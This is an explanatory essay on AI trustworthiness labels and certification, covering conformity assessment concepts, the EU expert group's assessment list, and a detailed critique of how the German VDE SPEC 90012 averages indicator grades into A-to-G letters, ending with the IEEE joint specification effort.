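# Assessing and Labelling the Trustworthiness of AI Systems

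## What an AI trustworthiness label is and what stands behind it

An AI trustworthiness label is a short public mark, or a small set of grades, that summarises an assessment of an AI system for people who will not read the full report. It might serve a hospital buying diagnostic software, a town hall comparing chatbots, or a loan applicant who did not choose the system that scored the application. *Report on Selection of AI Trust Label* (2023), from the EU-funded project Adra-e, covers labels and related tools: certificates, seals, kitemarks, rating frameworks, audits and codes of conduct.

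Most of these marks are called "trust" labels, which blurs the difference between trust and trustworthiness. Trustworthiness is the set of properties that would justify relying on a system, while trust is the attitude of the person who relies on it. ISO and IEC, the two international organisations that jointly write most global standards for information technology, make this distinction in *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020). It defines trust as the degree to which a user has confidence that a product will behave as intended, and trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Adra-e, by contrast, treats trustworthiness as confidence that a system will act as intended, which is ISO/IEC's definition of trust. Confusing the two matters for labelling because a well-designed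 badge can raise trust without any change to the system.

In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, a member of the EU's expert group on AI calls the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. This is a fair point about moral responsibility, which stays with the companies and people involved. It is a weaker objection to labels, since engineers can still assess whether a system has properties that justify relying on it, much as they do with a bridge.

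### What the buyer cannot see

The provider of an AI system knows more about it than the buyer does. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is the classic account of the harm it causes.

Suppose the quality x of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price, p. Owners sell only if their car is worth no more than p to them. For any price up to 2, the cars on offer have an average quality of p/2, so the average car is worth 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, to a buyer, which is less than the price. If the price drops, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and average quality falls too. Above a price of 2, every car is for sale, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No car is sold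 at any price, even though buyers value every car more than its owner does. When both sides have the same information, trade resumes, with a gain of up to half a unit of value per car.

Akerlof chose cars as his example because they are easy to understand, and real markets rarely vanish like this. The concern with AI is a milder version, in which a provider who spends a year removing bias from a hiring tool has to sell it at the same price as a rival who spent a week on marketing instead.

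Some properties of an AI system are harder to verify than others. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) borrows two terms from management research to describe them. Credence attributes show up only as trends over many observations. A job applicant learns almost nothing about a hiring system's bias from one rejection, but someone with data on ten thousand decisions can measure it. Potemkin attributes, such as whether the developer tested the system rigorously before release, can't be observed from outside at all. A third party can help by pooling observations of credence attributes and by getting inside access to check Potemkin attributes, but it has to be credible. Akerlof makes this point about schools, whose grades certify a pupil's talent to employers only if employers consider the school reliable.

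### From requirement to mark: a refrigerator

Among the established marks that Cihon and colleagues mention is EnergyStar, the US programme for energy-efficient appliances. Take a refrigerator that carries it.

Someone first sets a requirement, here a limit on yearly electricity use for a refrigerator of a given size. A test method then specifies conditions such as room temperature. Without it the limit would be meaningless, since the same refrigerator uses more power in a hot kitchen. A laboratory runs the test, a certification body reviews the result, and the manufacturer may then put the logo on the door, which is the only part of this process the shopper sees.

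ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines the general vocabulary for this chain. Conformity assessment is any demonstration that an object meets specified requirements. The rules and procedures for one kind of object make up a scheme. The scheme owner develops and maintains them, and may be a government, a trade association or the body that carries out the assessments. An attestation is the statement at the end that the object has met the requirements. By itself, it gives no contractual or legal guarantee.

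The laboratory is credible because an accreditation body has examined it. Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent. It covers only specific activities, so a laboratory accredited to test refrigerators is not thereby accredited to judge whether a hiring tool is fair. Accreditation bodies inspect one another, with no higher authority above them. Since 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) has run the worldwide arrangement under which these bodies recognise each other's work, replacing two older organisations, ILAC and IAF. The arrangement relies on peer evaluation against a common standard, ISO/IEC 17011. *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, from the British accreditation body UKAS, puts the membership at 142 countries.

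The weakest part of AI assessment has been the test method, and an accredited assessor who applies a poor method consistently will still get poor results. Fairness, for example, has several competing definitions, whereas energy use can be measured in kilowatt-hours, which are the same everywhere. Cihon and colleagues judged in 2021 that documentation of training data and models was perhaps the most mature area, while methods for checking fairness, explainability, safety and security were still under development.

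### Specifications, standards and laws

The requirements themselves can come from documents of quite different standing.

A consortium specification is the quickest to write. Companies and institutes form a group to write it, agree on the text among themselves, and publish it, often under the name of a standards body. They don't need agreement from anyone outside the group. VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, publishes such specifications, including the one behind a German scheme that grades AI products from A to G.

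A consensus standard takes longer because outsiders get a say. As the AI Standards Hub describes the usual sequence, a working group of experts writes a draft, stakeholders comment and vote, and a draft that fails goes back for another round. The bodies differ in who votes:

- ISO and IEC work through national standards bodies. At ISO, a draft circulates for three months and passes if two-thirds of the countries active in the committee support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.
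- CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts, also work through national bodies, but weight the votes by the size of the country. Their members have to adopt the result and withdraw national standards that conflict with it. Some of their standards acquire a special role in EU law, as harmonised standards.
- IEEE, the international association of engineers, has no national delegations. Individuals or companies join a balloting group, of whom at least 75% must return a ballot and at least 75% of those voting must approve.

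VDE also takes part in formal standardisation, since it runs the commission that represents Germany in IEC and CENELEC. Its logo can therefore appear both on a document that twenty organisations wrote for themselves and on one that national committees across Europe voted for. Even such a vote is evidence only that the committees accepted the document, not that a test in it measures what its name suggests.

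Both kinds of document are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them mandatory. A law binds the provider whether or not the provider agrees to it, and can make a mark a condition of sale, as EU law does with the CE mark on many products.

### Who checks, and what they look at

ISO and IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the product. A first-party assessment is done by the provider, or by an outside consultant working under the provider's control. A second-party assessor, such as a purchasing department or a consumer organisation, has an interest in the product as a user. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Only a third party's attestation counts as certification. A provider's attestation of its own product is called a declaration.

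Writers on AI often speak of "self-certification", which in these terms is a self-assessment followed by a declaration. Adra-e reports that fourteen EU member states, including France, Ireland and the Netherlands, have argued for it as a way to encourage good practice without slowing innovation. Self-certification creates a conflict of interest, though Cihon and colleagues think that audits and liability rules can sometimes contain it. They also want independent assessors to gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. A third party that works only from those documents is little better than self-assessment. But a very burdensome assessment may drive away good providers, and then people can no longer infer much about a product from the absence of a label.

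What assessors examine varies just as much. They may look at an organisation, to check whether it has assigned responsibilities and reviews its risks. Assessments against ISO 9001, for quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001, for AI management, work this way. Assessors may also look at a development process, meaning how a team chose its data, tested a particular system and recorded the results. Or they may look at how the finished system behaves, such as its error rate for different groups of people. Good management makes it more likely that a system will behave well, but does not guarantee it.

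The best evidence that management certificates have an effect comes from outside AI. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, in which certified companies more often had the required practices and companies with those practices performed better environmentally. These are correlations, and revenue may explain part of them, since Cihon and colleagues also note that companies with higher revenues tend to adopt such standards more seriously.

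On this account, certificates fail in two ways. The holder may not really meet the criteria, which the management literature calls symbol-substance decoupling, or may meet them without achieving the goal, which it calls means-ends decoupling. For example, a rule that requires a particular demographically diverse dataset works until a better one appears, and then it holds compliant developers back. More rigorous auditing would fix the first problem but not the second.

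### Pass marks and grades

EnergyStar is a pass/fail mark for products such as refrigerators. Such a mark is easy to read, but it does not help buyers tell excellent products from barely adequate ones, so the problem Akerlof described remains among the products that pass. The label also gives providers no reason to do better than the minimum.

A graded label keeps more of the information. *Evaluation methods and frameworks* (Scher, Kopeinik et al., 2024) compares the German A-to-G scheme with Nutri-Score, the coloured letter on European food packaging. A grade requires an aggregation rule, which combines many separate findings into one. If a system protects privacy very well but provides poor explanations, somebody has to decide whether the overall result is a B, a D, or two letters side by side. That decision is a value judgement, and the printed letter does not show it. ISO/IEC's overview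 of AI trustworthiness avoids the issue by placing levels of trustworthiness outside its scope.

### The seven requirements of the EU expert group

Much of what current schemes check comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI presented in April 2019. The European Commission had set up the 52-member group the year before. Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements. The group turned these requirements into a questionnaire after a pilot in the second half of 2019, which had more than 350 participants according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. The table gives one question for each requirement, paraphrased from the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*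 (2020).

| Requirement | What it covers | A question for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Whether people stay in charge and know they are dealing with AI | Is there a stop button or another safe way to abort? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, accuracy, reliability and fall-back plans | Have you tried to attack your own system? |
| Privacy and data governance | Use and protection of personal data | Have you carried out a data protection impact assessment? |
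| Transparency | Traceable decisions, explanations, honest communication of limits | Can you trace which data led to a given decision? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Unfair bias, accessibility, participation | Did you consult affected communities on the definition of fairness? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Energy use, work, democracy | Could the system de-skill the workforce? |
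| Accountability | Auditability, risk management, redress | Can independent third parties audit the system? |

Scher and colleagues count 135 yes-or-no questions, although a few need a fuller answer, such as how exposed the system is to cyber-attack. The expert group recommends that a mixed team answer them, including developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers, purchasing staff and the employees who will use the system. The team should first assess the system's impact on fundamental rights.

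The list was meant to provoke reflection, and it makes a poor basis for a label as it stands. Organisations may add or leave out questions to suit their sector, so two completed lists may not be comparable. Many questions concern whether a procedure exists, so a developer that has measured fairness can truthfully answer "yes" even if the results were bad. The High-Level Expert Group on AI disclaims any guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, noted in 2020 that the list was voluntary and that companies had no formal way to signal that they followed it.

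The set of headings lasted. When Scher and colleagues compared seven assessment frameworks, from a general audit catalogue to a 55-question list for medical imaging, they could sort the contents into fairness, autonomy and control, environmental and societal impact, transparency, reliability, security and safety, and data protection. This is nearly the expert group's list, except that robustness and safety are split into two headings and accountability no longer has its own. Agreeing on headings is easy, however, and the same comparison found large differences in detail. Some frameworks were not detailed enough for an auditor to assess every dimension they name.

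### Four questions to put to every scheme

The check behind a label may cover an organisation, a process or a system's behaviour, and readers cannot tell which from a word like "fairness" on the label.

Anyone relying on a trustworthiness label needs to know who assessed the system, who pays the assessor, whether the assessor examined the system itself or only paperwork, and whether the assessor is accredited for this task.

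A trustworthiness label should make clear which version and which use of the system it covers, and whether it shows a minimum standard met or a position on a scale.

The date when a label lapses matters less for a refrigerator than for an AI system, because the refrigerator will work next year much as it did in the laboratory. An AI system's performance can depart from its test results in two ways. The system itself may change, because the provider updates it or because it goes on learning in use. Or the system may stay the same while the data and conditions around it change, which is called drift. For example, if a credit model was trained in good economic years, its measured accuracy becomes a poor guide in a recession, even though nobody has changed the code. A system can also cause drift itself, as when fraudsters change their behaviour in response to a fraud filter and the patterns it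 learned from stop occurring. The High-Level Expert Group on AI asked whether a system's operation can invalidate the data or assumptions behind its training, and whether the developer has a way of noticing when a changed system needs a new review.

In conformity assessment, ISO/IEC define surveillance as the systematic repetition of assessment to keep a statement of conformity valid, and provide for suspending or withdrawing the statement when the requirements are no longer met. These measures all depend on someone reassessing the system. An expiry date three years away is of little use if the model changes every month, and renewing a certificate after every update may cost more than the provider is willing to pay.

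## The German specification that grades AI products from A to G

By 2020, governments, companies and research groups had published well over a hundred sets of guidelines for ethical AI. Nearly all named values such as privacy, fairness and transparency, but it remained unclear how developers should apply these values or how outsiders could check whether they had. The AI Ethics Impact Group tried to solve both problems in *From Principles to Practice* (2020). VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, led the group, which included philosophers, computer scientists, physicists and engineers. Two years later, VDE turned the group's approach into a specification with scoring rules detailed enough for anyone to work out how a given product would score.

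### A label and a risk matrix

In *Putting Ethics into Practice in Artificial Intelligence*, published by Stuttgart's High-Performance Computing Center (HLRS), group member Andreas Kaminski, who leads the center's philosophy department, explains why the group rejected other approaches. Writing ethical rules into the algorithm would require an international consensus that nobody could reach, and ethics boards inside companies could quickly become a formality. The group preferred to describe a system's properties in a standard form and let regulators and buyers decide what they would accept.

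The proposed label is modelled on the EU's energy label for household appliances. It would give a letter grade to each of six values: transparency, accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability. The scale would have five to seven levels, with A for complete or nearly complete fulfilment. The Bertelsmann Stiftung contrasts these graded ratings with a simple yes/no seal of quality.

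The group compared existing guidelines to choose the values. The project's leader at VDE, Sebastian Hallensleben, later showed a table of 21 such guidelines in *Operationalising Trust* (2023). Privacy, accountability and fairness each appear in 17 of them. Only one mentions the resources and labour behind AI, such as energy use and the human work of labelling data. The group included both anyway, so it did not choose values only by how often they appeared.

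The label describes a product but does not determine whether it is good enough for a particular use, so the group added a risk matrix from earlier work by Krafft and Zweig. One axis is the intensity of potential harm, which covers effects on fundamental rights, the number of people affected and the impact on society as a whole. The other is how much people depend on the decision, which is lower if a human filters the system's output or if people can switch to another system or challenge the result. The same recommendation algorithm can fall almost anywhere in the matrix, depending on its use, with clothing advertisements in one corner and access to medicines in the opposite one. The group rejected measuring harm as damage multiplied by probability, because that would rate leaving home without an umbrella before a storm the same as a nuclear accident.

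The matrix has five classes. Systems in class 0, where the group expected most AI systems to fall, need no rating. Class 1 systems have some transparency duties, such as providing an interface through which outsiders can analyse the system as a black box. In class 2, outsiders must also be able to verify the operator's claims about quality, and in class 3, humans must be able to understand the system's decisions. Class 4 is for uses such as autonomous weapons, where regulators should prohibit machine learning. A regulator could link the label to the matrix, for example by requiring at least a B on every value in class 2. In the group's view, only the label and the matrix together could determine whether a system was ethical in a given situation.

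### From a value to something an assessor can check

The grades are based on the VCIO model, named after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value such as transparency is too abstract to check directly, so criteria, such as the documentation of data sets, define when a product fulfils it. Indicators are questions used to check whether the product meets a criterion, such as whether the developer has recorded where the data came from. Observables are the possible answers, ordered from best to worst, and the assessor picks the one that matches the facts.

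The AI Ethics Impact Group holds that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. In its example, everyone may agree that a lake's water quality matters, but people who drink from the lake will judge it by a different criterion from people who fish in it. Phosphate is an indicator for both criteria, but a low level is better for drinking water than for the fish population. Measuring the phosphate in the lake therefore doesn't settle how much there should be.

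Each step from "fairness" to a question on a form requires a new value judgement. Someone has to decide which groups of people count, which kinds of unequal treatment matter, and what deserves a B instead of a C. The group wanted stakeholders to negotiate all of this in detail, so a grade's authority depends partly on who took part.

### Who wrote the specification

*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) turned the model into a scheme that companies can apply. VDE published it on 25 April 2022 as VDE SPEC 90012. Christoph Peylo of Bosch and Dirk Slama of the Digital Trust Forum initiated the work, and Hallensleben led it. Ten of the 17 experts in the project group came from BASF, Siemens, SAP and the testing company TÜV Süd, and the other seven from universities, research institutes and the think tank iRights.Lab.

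This is a consortium specification, and VDE published no draft for comment. The list of experts includes no consumer organisation, no trade union and no group representing the people whom AI systems assess. That is a narrow base for a text that, by its own account, contains value judgements at every level.

The specification grades five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Fairness has replaced justice, and environmental sustainability no longer has its own letter grade but is one of three criteria within fairness. The specification has 15 criteria and 53 indicators, and no longer includes the risk matrix. VDE still lists version 1.0 among its building blocks for demonstrating trust in AI, and the IEEE Standards Association used it in 2024 as one basis for a joint specification.

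### One indicator through all its grades

Indicator R2.1, under reliability, concerns drift. The assessor must check whether the provider's management of the system can cope with changes in the "operational domain", the environments and situations that the system can reasonably encounter. R2.1 is one of the few indicators with a separate description for each of the seven grades.

| Grade | What the provider does |
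|---|---|
| A | Monitors and tests the model continuously, with integrity checks, across the full operational domain |
| B | Does the same, but only for the important areas of the domain |
| C | Monitors and tests those important areas regularly instead of continuously |
| D | Monitors and tests occasionally, with integrity checks |
| E | Monitors and tests occasionally, without integrity checks |
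| F | Tests occasionally, without monitoring |
| G | Does none of this |

The order is sensible, and a developer can see what to do next to earn a better grade. Strehlitz (2022), in *Trust in AI*, lists this among the scheme's benefits. But Hauschke and Hildebrandt do not define "continuous", "regular" or "occasional", or explain which areas of a domain are important. One assessor might consider monthly tests regular and give a C, while another might consider them occasional and give a D.

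The R2.1 grade also depends only on the monitoring, so a provider that continuously monitors a credit model earns an A even if the model's accuracy falls month after month. Hauschke and Hildebrandt set no expiry date for the grades on the label and don't require a new assessment after an update.

Other indicators allow fewer grades. P1.1, which covers whether the organisation complies with the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), allows only an A or a G.

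### How 53 grades become five

The assessor converts each letter into points, from 0 for A to 6 for G. The assessor then averages the points within each criterion and rounds the result to get the criterion's letter, and averages the criteria in the same way to get the letter for each value. A product has five letters, one for each value, and no overall grade.

Within a criterion, two kinds of indicator can override the average:

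- A negative anchor is a necessary condition. A G on it makes the whole criterion a G, however good the other grades are. Anything from F upwards counts as an ordinary score.
- A positive anchor is a sufficient condition. An A on it makes the whole criterion an A, and anything lower counts as an ordinary score.

The assessor checks the negative anchors first and stops if any is graded G, so a failed negative anchor outweighs a fulfilled positive one. If two indicators are alternative ways to achieve the same aim, they count as one, with the better of the two grades.

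The assessor skips any indicator that does not apply to the product and averages the rest. For example, a criterion with one indicator graded A and another graded D averages 1.5 and gets a C, but if the second indicator does not apply, the criterion gets an A.

The five indicators on human oversight cover three arrangements, in which a person makes the final decision, can intervene in every decision cycle, or can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. The assessor may skip any of the five that apply to an arrangement the product does not use. Hauschke and Hildebrandt make no separate provision for a product that uses none of the three, so their rules, read literally, allow the assessor to drop the oversight criterion for a system that has no human oversight.

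When a product contains several models or data sets that would get different grades on the same indicator, the lowest grade counts. If a hiring tool uses five data sets and the developer has recorded the origin of only four, the tool gets a G on T1.1, the indicator for data origin.

Finally, suppliers can earn grades for components, and the company that builds the finished product may adopt these grades without checking them again. This partial label saves work when many products share one component. It suits some indicators better than others. A supplier can document once where its training data came from, but whether the data fit the intended purpose, which is part of indicator R1.2, depends on what the customer builds.

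### What the averages hide

Hauschke and Hildebrandt tell the assessor to round the average "to the next integer", which could mean the nearest whole number or the next one up. Their example, in which an A and a B average 0.5 and become a B, fits both readings. The table shows where the two readings agree and where they differ.

| Grades to combine | Average | Rounding to the nearest | Rounding up |
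|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A, B | 0.25 | A | B |
| A, A, A, G | 1.5 | C | C |
| A, A, A, G, where the G is on a negative anchor | none taken | G | G |
| Three criteria with A, A, G | 2 | C | C |

The second and third rows have the same answers but end four grades apart, so the result depends heavily on which indicators are negative anchors. The tables in version 1.0 mark no negative anchors and only one positive anchor, P2.1, on the anonymity of data. In Hallensleben's slides, an earlier version of T1.1 is a negative anchor because documenting the data's origin is a prerequisite for the questions that follow it. Under version 1.0 as published, however, one G and three As produce a C.

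Values have no anchors, so failing one criterion never fails the whole value. Privacy has three criteria, and the first is graded on P1.1 alone. A company that violates the GDPR gets a G on that criterion, but if it earns As on the other two, protection of personal data and consent, its product gets a C for privacy. This may be defensible, since the violation could lie in another part of the business, but the buyer sees the same C as for a product that is middling on all three criteria.

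The fairness grade is more worrying because it averages three criteria: fairness during development, working conditions in the supply chain, and ecological sustainability. Suppose the developer of a hiring tool has no definition of fairness and no metric for it, has never examined the data for bias, and gets a G on all seven indicators of the first criterion. The developer can still earn As on the other two by monitoring its suppliers thoroughly, running its servers on renewable energy and handling its electronic waste properly. With A counted as 0 and G as 6, the three grades average 2, so the hiring tool gets a C for fairness.

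Averaging in two stages also gives the indicators unequal weights, which nobody seems to have chosen. Each criterion counts equally within its value, however many indicators it contains. The analysis of data for bias (F1.6) is one of seven indicators in one of three criteria, so before rounding it determines 1/21 of the fairness grade. The share of renewable energy in the developer's data centres (F3.1) determines 1/9, more than twice as much. Under reliability, R2.1 counts for 1/4 of the grade, while each of the eight indicators on design counts for 1/16.

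### Rounding twice

The assessor rounds once for each criterion and again for the value, so rounding errors can add up. For example, a value might have three criteria with two indicators each, graded A and B, A and B, and A and A. The criteria average 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Rounded to the nearest whole number, with halves going up as in the official example, they become B, B and A. These average 0.67, so the value gets a B. A single average over all six indicators would have been 0.33, which rounds to an A.

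Averaging in stages can also raise a grade. Suppose a value has three criteria with three indicators each, graded A, A, B in two criteria and B, B, B in the third. The criteria average 0.33, 0.33 and 1, and become A, A and B. The value then averages 0.33 and gets an A, although a single average over all nine indicators would be 0.56 and give a B.

The choice between the two readings of "next integer" has a larger effect. If assessors always round up, a single B anywhere lowers the whole value to a B, so an A means a perfect score, except in criteria settled by a positive anchor. If they round to the nearest integer, a product can get an A despite real weaknesses. For example, a system gets a D on R1.3, an indicator of development quality, if its developer tested it, possibly only in simulation, but did not document a testing strategy. With As on the other seven indicators in that criterion,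 the average is 3/8, or 0.375, which rounds to an A. If the criterion for operation is also an A, the product gets an A for reliability.

Two certification bodies that read the phrase differently would therefore give the same product different labels. One clearer sentence would fix this, but until then, buyers should treat a one-letter difference between products with caution.

### The earlier advice against averaging

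The AI Ethics Impact Group had recommended a different aggregation rule in 2020. It favoured minimum requirements over averaging for AI because it regarded all indicators as necessary conditions that "cannot be set off against or substituted for each other". When schools average marks, a good mark in one mathematics test makes up for a bad mark in another. Water quality ratings use minimum requirements, so a bad phosphate level lowers the rating whatever the salt level is. In AI, checking a system for bias has no effect if the developer does nothing about the bias it finds.

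The group also noted that, under minimum requirements, a provider whose overall grade is held at B by one indicator gains nothing by improving the others. To address this, the group suggested adding a plus sign to the letter for products that exceed the minimum on several indicators.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt adopted averages without explaining the change. Averages reward any improvement that isn't lost in rounding, and they keep most products from getting an F or G because of a single gap. But they also allow the kind of substitution that the group had warned against. Negative anchors, which apply the strict rule only to the most important indicators, would have been a reasonable compromise, but the specification designated none.

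In *Implementing AI ethics* (2025), Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand, who was one of the 2020 group, want to strengthen the anchors. Their main case is a robot that searches for radioactive sources to keep emergency crews out of danger. They imagine that it gets a D for protection against attacks (R1.6) because the developer has only partly defined its security measures. Under the ordinary rules, a D is a score like any other. They argue that when lives depend on the robot, a D should already count as failure, and that the failure may need to carry all the way up to the value. In their example, carrying it up lowers the final grade from B to D.

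They would not apply this strictness everywhere. They give the example of an app that swaps faces in photographs for fun and works less well when one person is white and the other is a person of colour. They suggest that some people might accept averaging there, provided the low grade for non-discrimination is visible. The anchors, the failing grade and how far up it carries would therefore have to vary from one use to the next. This is more sensible ethically, but it weakens the main attraction of a label, because two products with a B are comparable only if they were graded by the same rules.

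### Paperwork and behaviour

Of the 53 indicators, about 22 concern records and disclosure, such as whether documentation exists and who may see it. Roughly another 22 concern steps the organisation has taken, such as consulting affected people, setting up a complaints channel or running tests. Only about seven describe properties of the system or its data, including how far the model can be explained, whether someone could extract personal data from it, and which fallback mechanisms it has. The remaining two cover GDPR compliance and renewable energy use. Several indicators fit more than one category, so another reader might classify a few differently, but the overall distribution would be similar.

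The renewable energy indicator is also the only one whose grades depend on a measured number, with thresholds from 20% to 99%. No indicator includes a maximum error rate, a minimum accuracy or a limit on the difference in performance between groups.

In another imaginary case from Martin and colleagues, a robot also has to find people in the danger zone, and its detection rate is 95% for most people but only 50% for people of colour. They treat this as a failure of the fairness criterion. But the grade on F1.5, the indicator for fairness metrics, depends on whether the developer uses several suitable metrics, worked them out with the affected groups and documents them publicly. A developer could do all of that, publish the two percentages and earn an A on the indicator even though the robot still misses half of the people of colour.

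Documents are worth examining because they can show how carefully a developer tested a system, and because nobody can investigate a problem later without records of the data. The AI Ethics Impact Group therefore wanted to assess both the process and the system itself. It warned that process requirements alone invite "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. The specification has so few indicators on the system itself that it comes close to what the group hoped to avoid.

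*Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) sets out an alternative that draws on certification work by the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA and two research partners. The assessor would define the application domain statistically, set minimum performance requirements according to the risk, and then test the finished model on independent random samples. VDE SPEC 90012 covers the beginning of this procedure reasonably well, since R1.1 rewards a precise description of the conditions in which the system should work. R1.3 rewards testing within those conditions, but the specification does not require the system to achieve a particular result.

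Transparency has a narrower meaning in the specification than many readers will expect. In VDE dialog's *AI automates human decisions* (2022), Hallensleben separates it from explainability. Transparency mostly means documenting training data and algorithms in a form that people can find and understand, and in principle a provider can offer unlimited transparency. Explaining why a neural network refused a loan to a particular person is much harder, and he was unsure whether it was possible.

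The specification includes explanations under a criterion called intelligibility, which is one of four criteria for transparency. The other three cover documentation and access. If a lender's system gets a G for intelligibility and As for the other three, the average is 1.5 and the system gets a C for transparency. A rejected applicant who sees that C may reasonably expect some explanation of the decision, but the lender would be unable to give one.

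### No minimum and no risk class

Hauschke and Hildebrandt state that their description is independent of the risk a product poses and sets no minimum requirements. A product with five Gs therefore conforms to the specification as long as its label reports those grades correctly. Companies, users and public bodies can set their own minimum levels. In a slide presentation, Hallensleben calls the choice of acceptable levels for a given application "a political decision, taken differently in every jurisdiction".

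This division of labour has advantages. A small consortium dominated by industry has no mandate to decide how fair a hiring tool must be, and a supplier often does not know every purpose for which customers will use its product. The same grades can also serve different rules. Strehlitz gives the example of a company that checks the transparency grade before it buys a system for credit applications, and adds that lawmakers could require certain grades for certain purposes.

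The drawback is that the label doesn't show whether a product is safe for a particular purpose, which is what most people will want to know. A D for reliability might be tolerable in a program that recommends films but alarming in one that recommends drug doses. In 2020 the risk matrix indicated which grades a given use required. Without it or some legal equivalent, buyers have to work out the necessary grades themselves, which a hospital's purchasing department may manage but a patient will not.

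A product's rating is also not fully separate from its use. The AI Ethics Impact Group argued that software predicting whether offenders will reoffend should get the same rating whether a court uses it in a parole hearing or a social worker uses it to plan support after release. But several of the 2022 indicators depend on the use. To grade R1.2, the assessor must know the intended purpose, and F1.2 requires a list of target groups, which may differ between the two settings. A label therefore needs to state the product's use, even if it leaves out risk.

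Who should do the grading was also unsettled. The AI Ethics Impact Group first proposed requiring an independent assessment for grades A to D, while letting manufacturers declare an E, F or G themselves. The rule is clever because few companies have a reason to falsely claim a low grade. Hallensleben's slides from July 2023 instead described a scheme in which companies could choose between self-declaration and an audit by an approved certification institution. The AI Trust Alliance, which was still being set up, would license the label to its members and list the products in a database. If a self-declared A and an audited A look the same on the product, buyers lose the information they most need to judge how far to trust the grade.

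### Can a value have a grade?

Some critics would reject the letter grades even if the scoring were flawless. In *Valuation Pipelines in AI*, Mouser (2025) argues that fairness does not seem to be an existing but hidden quantity, so starting with metrics is likely to obscure the moral concerns behind them. On this view, a hiring tool has no amount of fairness comparable to the kilowatt-hours a refrigerator uses.

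The AI Ethics Impact Group had conceded much of this when it said that the lower levels do not follow from the higher ones. On its account, a B for fairness summarises answers to questions that people have agreed to ask, and different people might have agreed on different questions. Martin and colleagues did rearrange the scheme, placing transparency, privacy, accountability and reliability one level lower, as principles, and keeping only well-being, justice and understanding as values. The grade can still be useful as a shared convention, as school marks are, but borrowing the letters from the energy label makes it look like a physical measurement.

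The specification requires the developer to commit to a definition of fairness (F1.4) and choose metrics that match it (F1.5), rather than prescribing one metric for all products. This allows for disagreement about what fairness is, but makes products harder to compare. For example, one hiring tool could aim to select equal shares of men and women, while another aims to reject equal shares of qualified men and qualified women. If the share of applicants who are qualified differs between men and women, a tool can achieve one aim and fail the other. Both tools could earn an A, and a buyer could not tell from the grade which definition of fairness each one used.

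A more technical objection is that averaging the grades assumes every step between letters is the same size, although the letters only rank answers from better to worse. On R2.1, the step from A to B means extending continuous monitoring to fewer situations, while the step from F to G means giving up testing altogether, yet each counts as one point. Averaging also treats these steps as equivalent to a step in the working conditions of data labellers or in the design of a consent form. The scheme does not establish this equivalence.

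The main reply is that the specification never combines the values. A product might get an A for privacy, a D for transparency and a B for fairness, and the label would show all three. HLRS presents this as the source of the model's flexibility, because transparency may matter little in an industrial process and a great deal in medical care. Buyers can apply their own priorities instead of accepting a fixed formula for trading privacy against transparency.

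This is a good answer to the worry about trading one value against another, but the same reasoning applies within each value. If an A for privacy should not make up for a D in transparency, it is hard to see why clean electricity should make up for a failure to look for bias. The specification already produces a letter for each of its 15 criteria before the final averaging. Fifteen letters are too many for a badge, but a separate page could list them, so that the buyer of a hiring tool could see the G that was averaged into a C for fairness.

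## The IEEE project to merge rival schemes into one standard

In October 2022, the German consortium behind the A-to-G specification and the research programme Confiance.ai agreed to create a Franco-German AI label during 2023. Both groups included companies and research institutes, and Confiance.ai had 30 million euros of French public money and partners such as Airbus, Renault and Thales. According to the French news site ActuIA, the two groups planned to combine their earlier work into one list of characteristics of reliable AI, with an evaluation framework and performance indicators. In VDE's *Franco-German alliance develops label for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI)* (2022), Hallensleben predicted that only products with the label would ultimately succeed in the market.

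The label was not ready in 2023. On 21 November 2024, the IEEE Standards Association announced an intermediate step called Joint Specification V1.0. IEEE, VDE and Positive AI, an association of French companies, each contributed an existing scheme. IRT SystemX, a French research institute, took part as the coordinator of Confiance.ai.

### Two product schemes and a company label

IEEE's CertifAIEd scheme has four sets of criteria, covering transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The transparency criteria cover the values built into a system's design and how openly the developer discloses its choices, according to ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications*. CertifAIEd has separate certifications for products and individual professionals, so a company that employs a certified professional does not necessarily sell a certified product.

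For a product, an authorised assessor carries out both "profiling" and the assessment. Profiling appears to identify the ethical issues the product raises. IEEE authorises the assessors itself. The IEEE Standards Association's *Certificate of Recognition* for one lead assessor is valid for two years and carries the name of the association's managing director. This is weaker than accreditation, because the scheme's owner vouches for its own assessors.

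By November 2024, IEEE had authorised 167 assessors in 28 countries, but its announcement did not include the number of certified products. IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd* presents the City of Vienna as a certified user and describes a product registry programme. But a buyer would need to see assessment reports, with the criteria applied and the findings on each, to judge how strict the assessors are.

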